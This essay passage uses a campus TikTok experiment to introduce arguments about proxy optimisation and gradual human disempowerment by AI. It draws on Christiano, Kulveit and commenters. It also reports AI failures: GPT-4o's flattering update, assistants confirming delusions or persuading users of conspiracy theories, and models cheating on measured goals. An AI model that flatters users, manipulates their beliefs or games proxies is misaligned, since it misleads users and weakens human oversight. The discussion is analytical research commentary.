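| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user by the first measure, which economists normally use, but its presence on campus costs the same user $24 by the third.

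Both figures can be right, because they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student with average values. Using it while everybody else does is then worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must be worth −$24 − $55, or −$79. Given a choice between −$24 and −$79, she is better off using the app. Everyone else faces the same choice, and their use makes leaving worse for her. She can't reach $0 by herself because that would require the others to leave too.

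Whether the students could escape by agreement depends on a value that the three prices don't reveal. Imagine just two of them:

| | Her friend uses TikTok | Her friend doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **She uses it** | −$24 | Unknown |
| **She doesn't** | −$79 | $0 |

Suppose two friends use TikTok but would both prefer that neither did. If each would rather quit than use it without the other, they only need to quit together, because neither will then want to go back. If using it alone is still worth something to each of them, say $10, each will be tempted to return as soon as the other has left, so someone has to enforce their agreement to quit. The second case is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by using the app whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had used it.

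The middle row of prices suggests that many students are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even when they knew that other participants would get an offer to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to give it up. This isn't conclusive, because only some of the others would have accepted and most of the network would have remained. About 28% of TikTok users no longer needed any payment once they knew about the other offers, so a simple agreement might be enough for them.

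### How much the experiment shows

About 60% of the students who use TikTok and 46% of those who use Instagram would pay for everyone to leave the platform, but the rest would not. So some students would not prefer a plain ban on TikTok to the present situation, but everyone might prefer a ban with compensation. The average user would pay $24 for a ban, so the students who want TikTok gone could in principle pay the others enough to agree and still be better off. Nobody is in a position to organise these payments, though, and the argument is fragile for Instagram, where the average is only $6.

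The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may differ from those who refused. Participants thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would really happen. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so doubt probably led the study to understate the effect. The students' direct answers support the prices, since those who said they would prefer a world without the platform also tended to be willing to pay more for everyone to leave it (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *Product market traps in social media*, 2026). The overall shares differ, though. 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer such a world, while 60% and 46% would pay for everyone to leave.

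The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. The average student valued the apps' existence, and only 5% wanted a world without them, so the wording of the questions alone doesn't explain the negative values for TikTok and Instagram. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on the social platforms, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

This trap can exist without any AI, but optimisation can make it worse. Suppose that a change to TikTok's ranking makes non-users feel more excluded, so that being the only one without it is worth −$89 instead of −$79. Users are no better off and non-users are worse off, yet the average user would now have to be paid $65 to leave. Anyone who judges the platform by how reluctant people are to give it up will record an improvement. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make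 non-use unpleasant in this way. An algorithm that learns from engagement could find such changes that nobody had thought of.

Getting everyone off one platform may also just move them to another with the same problem. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. This also makes a collective exit easier to bear.

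### What failure might look like for a whole society

Some researchers think that processes like these could eventually direct whole societies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-known version of this argument in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Anyone can use trial and error to get better at persuading Bob, because the result is easy to measure. No quick test can show whether Bob has been helped to decide well, because that depends on what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help to create it.

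Christiano's further premises are roughly these:

1. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps most with goals that people can measure easily.
2. Institutions will therefore use it to pursue proxies, such as profit for companies or reported crime for the police.
3. As the optimisation gets stronger, the proxies come apart from what people wanted.
4. People repair the proxies for a while, but the work eventually becomes too complex for them, so they hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable.

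The police example shows why the fourth premise matters. A police force told to reduce complaints and make people feel safe can do this by preventing crime. Under enough optimisation pressure, according to Christiano, it will instead hide its failures and suppress complaints. The public also relies on complaints to learn that something is wrong, so suppressing them improves the force's measured performance while hiding the problem.

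He doesn't expect a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for some time, and informed observers would disagree about whether the situation was good. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, so countries would be in the same kind of trap as the students in the TikTok example.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with less emphasis on bad measures. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI systems will outcompete people in more and more economic and cultural roles. The economy and culture respond to human values partly because they need human participation, and as they need it less, people lose their means of influencing them. For instance, a government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy,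 educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from firms run by AI, that reason would weaken, even if no person or AI system wished anyone harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could happen without any sudden advance in AI, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If the people who use AI produce more, they will win even if their work reflects their values less well. A writer who would rather draft her own columns may then have to let an assistant draft them or lose her job to someone who uses one.

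### Whether people would notice and put it right

The most obvious objection is that people notice bad measures and change them. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson argues that systems that learn by trial and error have to make their mistakes in public. If a system meant to reduce crime lengthens crime report forms, reported crime will fall, but people will quickly realise why. The system would have to get caught many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and people could switch it off long before then. Hobson expects the result to be no worse aligned with what people want than modern capitalism.

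The GPT-4o episode supports Hobson, since a very widely used model went wrong and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. But the fault was obvious, and OpenAI could act alone. The users with false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data couldn't see what was wrong, and the students could see their problem but couldn't fix it individually. Hobson's argument is therefore strongest for obvious failures with one responsible owner, and Christiano is mainly worried about other kinds.

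Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubts that the situation Christiano describes would last. He argues that if people have fairly well-aligned AI systems, they will use them to build better ones and to undo things like Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they have already lost the power to do that, he thinks they will soon lose control altogether. Christiano grants that the period might be brief. He also says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so his story describes only the form he thinks failure would most likely take.

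Shulman is probably right that good advice would help institutions revise their targets. It would help much less with a trap. Many students already know they would be happier on a campus without TikTok, so an assistant that told them this would add little.

Both large-scale arguments also depend on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. Mass unemployment or public anger might well interrupt that progress. An interruption wouldn't necessarily restore anyone's influence, but it would give people a clear moment to object, which Christiano expects to be missing.

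Neither argument has been tested at the scale it describes. The studies of flattery, feeds and campuses show that the individual mechanisms exist, sometimes with modest effects. They can't show that the mechanisms would combine, or that every attempt to correct them would fail.

### Whether people's choices are the better guide

Another reply is that nothing needs fixing. People say they want calmer feeds and more honest assistants, but they keep choosing the other kind. On this view, their choices show what they value better than their survey answers do, because those answers reflect what they think they ought to value.

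The reply is partly convincing against Milli and colleagues, whose participants lost nothing by claiming to dislike angry tweets. It is much less convincing against the TikTok experiment, where students had money at stake both when they asked for payment to leave TikTok by themselves and when they gave up money to have everyone leave. A person's choice reveals a preference only among the available options, and in ordinary life nobody can choose to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues add that even fully rational people with perfect self-control could fall into such a trap.

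Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people value when the process has changed them. Users who rated a conversation highly after it had convinced them of a conspiracy theory did prefer it, but the conversation had helped to produce that preference. The same happens in value capture, as when somebody adopts the number on a fitness tracker as their goal. Still, anyone who overrules other people's choices in the name of those people's "real" values can easily substitute their own. It is safer to offer people the option or fact they were missing and see what they do.

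### Whether the AI system rejects the result too

In most of these cases, only people reject the result. Twitter's ranking algorithm had no stated principles, and the only goal it acted on favoured angry tweets that people lingered on. The students' prices and the regrets in the Claude conversations are good evidence that many people reject such outcomes. Not everyone does, though, and the judgement depends on the standpoint. The users whose beliefs had become distorted approved at the time, but would presumably object if they learned the facts.

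AI assistants are a better place to look for outcomes that both people and the AI reject, because an assistant can state principles that its own behaviour violates. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for honesty, but the GPT-4o update was flattering and disingenuous. This shows that OpenAI rejected the behaviour, but not that GPT-4o did, because the Model Spec is OpenAI's account of how its models should behave.

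The work of Sharma and colleagues comes slightly closer. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge conversations, about 60% of which came from a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 flagged assistants that had confirmed delusions or issued moral verdicts, and in over 95% of test cases its judgement was within one level of a person's on a four-level scale. So a model can identify the fault in a closely related model's answers. But the researchers supplied the criteria, so this is evidence that the model recognises the behaviour, not that it objects to it. Models' disavowals of their own cheating have the same weakness.

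None of these studies had a model judge flattery without supplied criteria, or tested whether it would act on its verdict when doing so lowered its rating. For now, the claim that people and an AI system have reached an outcome that both reject rests mostly on the gap between what assistants say about honesty and how they answer. That gap is enough to show that a system rejects the outcome in the thin sense, by the principles it states. But if the outcome ranks high by the goals that training gave the system, then the system has achieved those goals and only the people are worse off.
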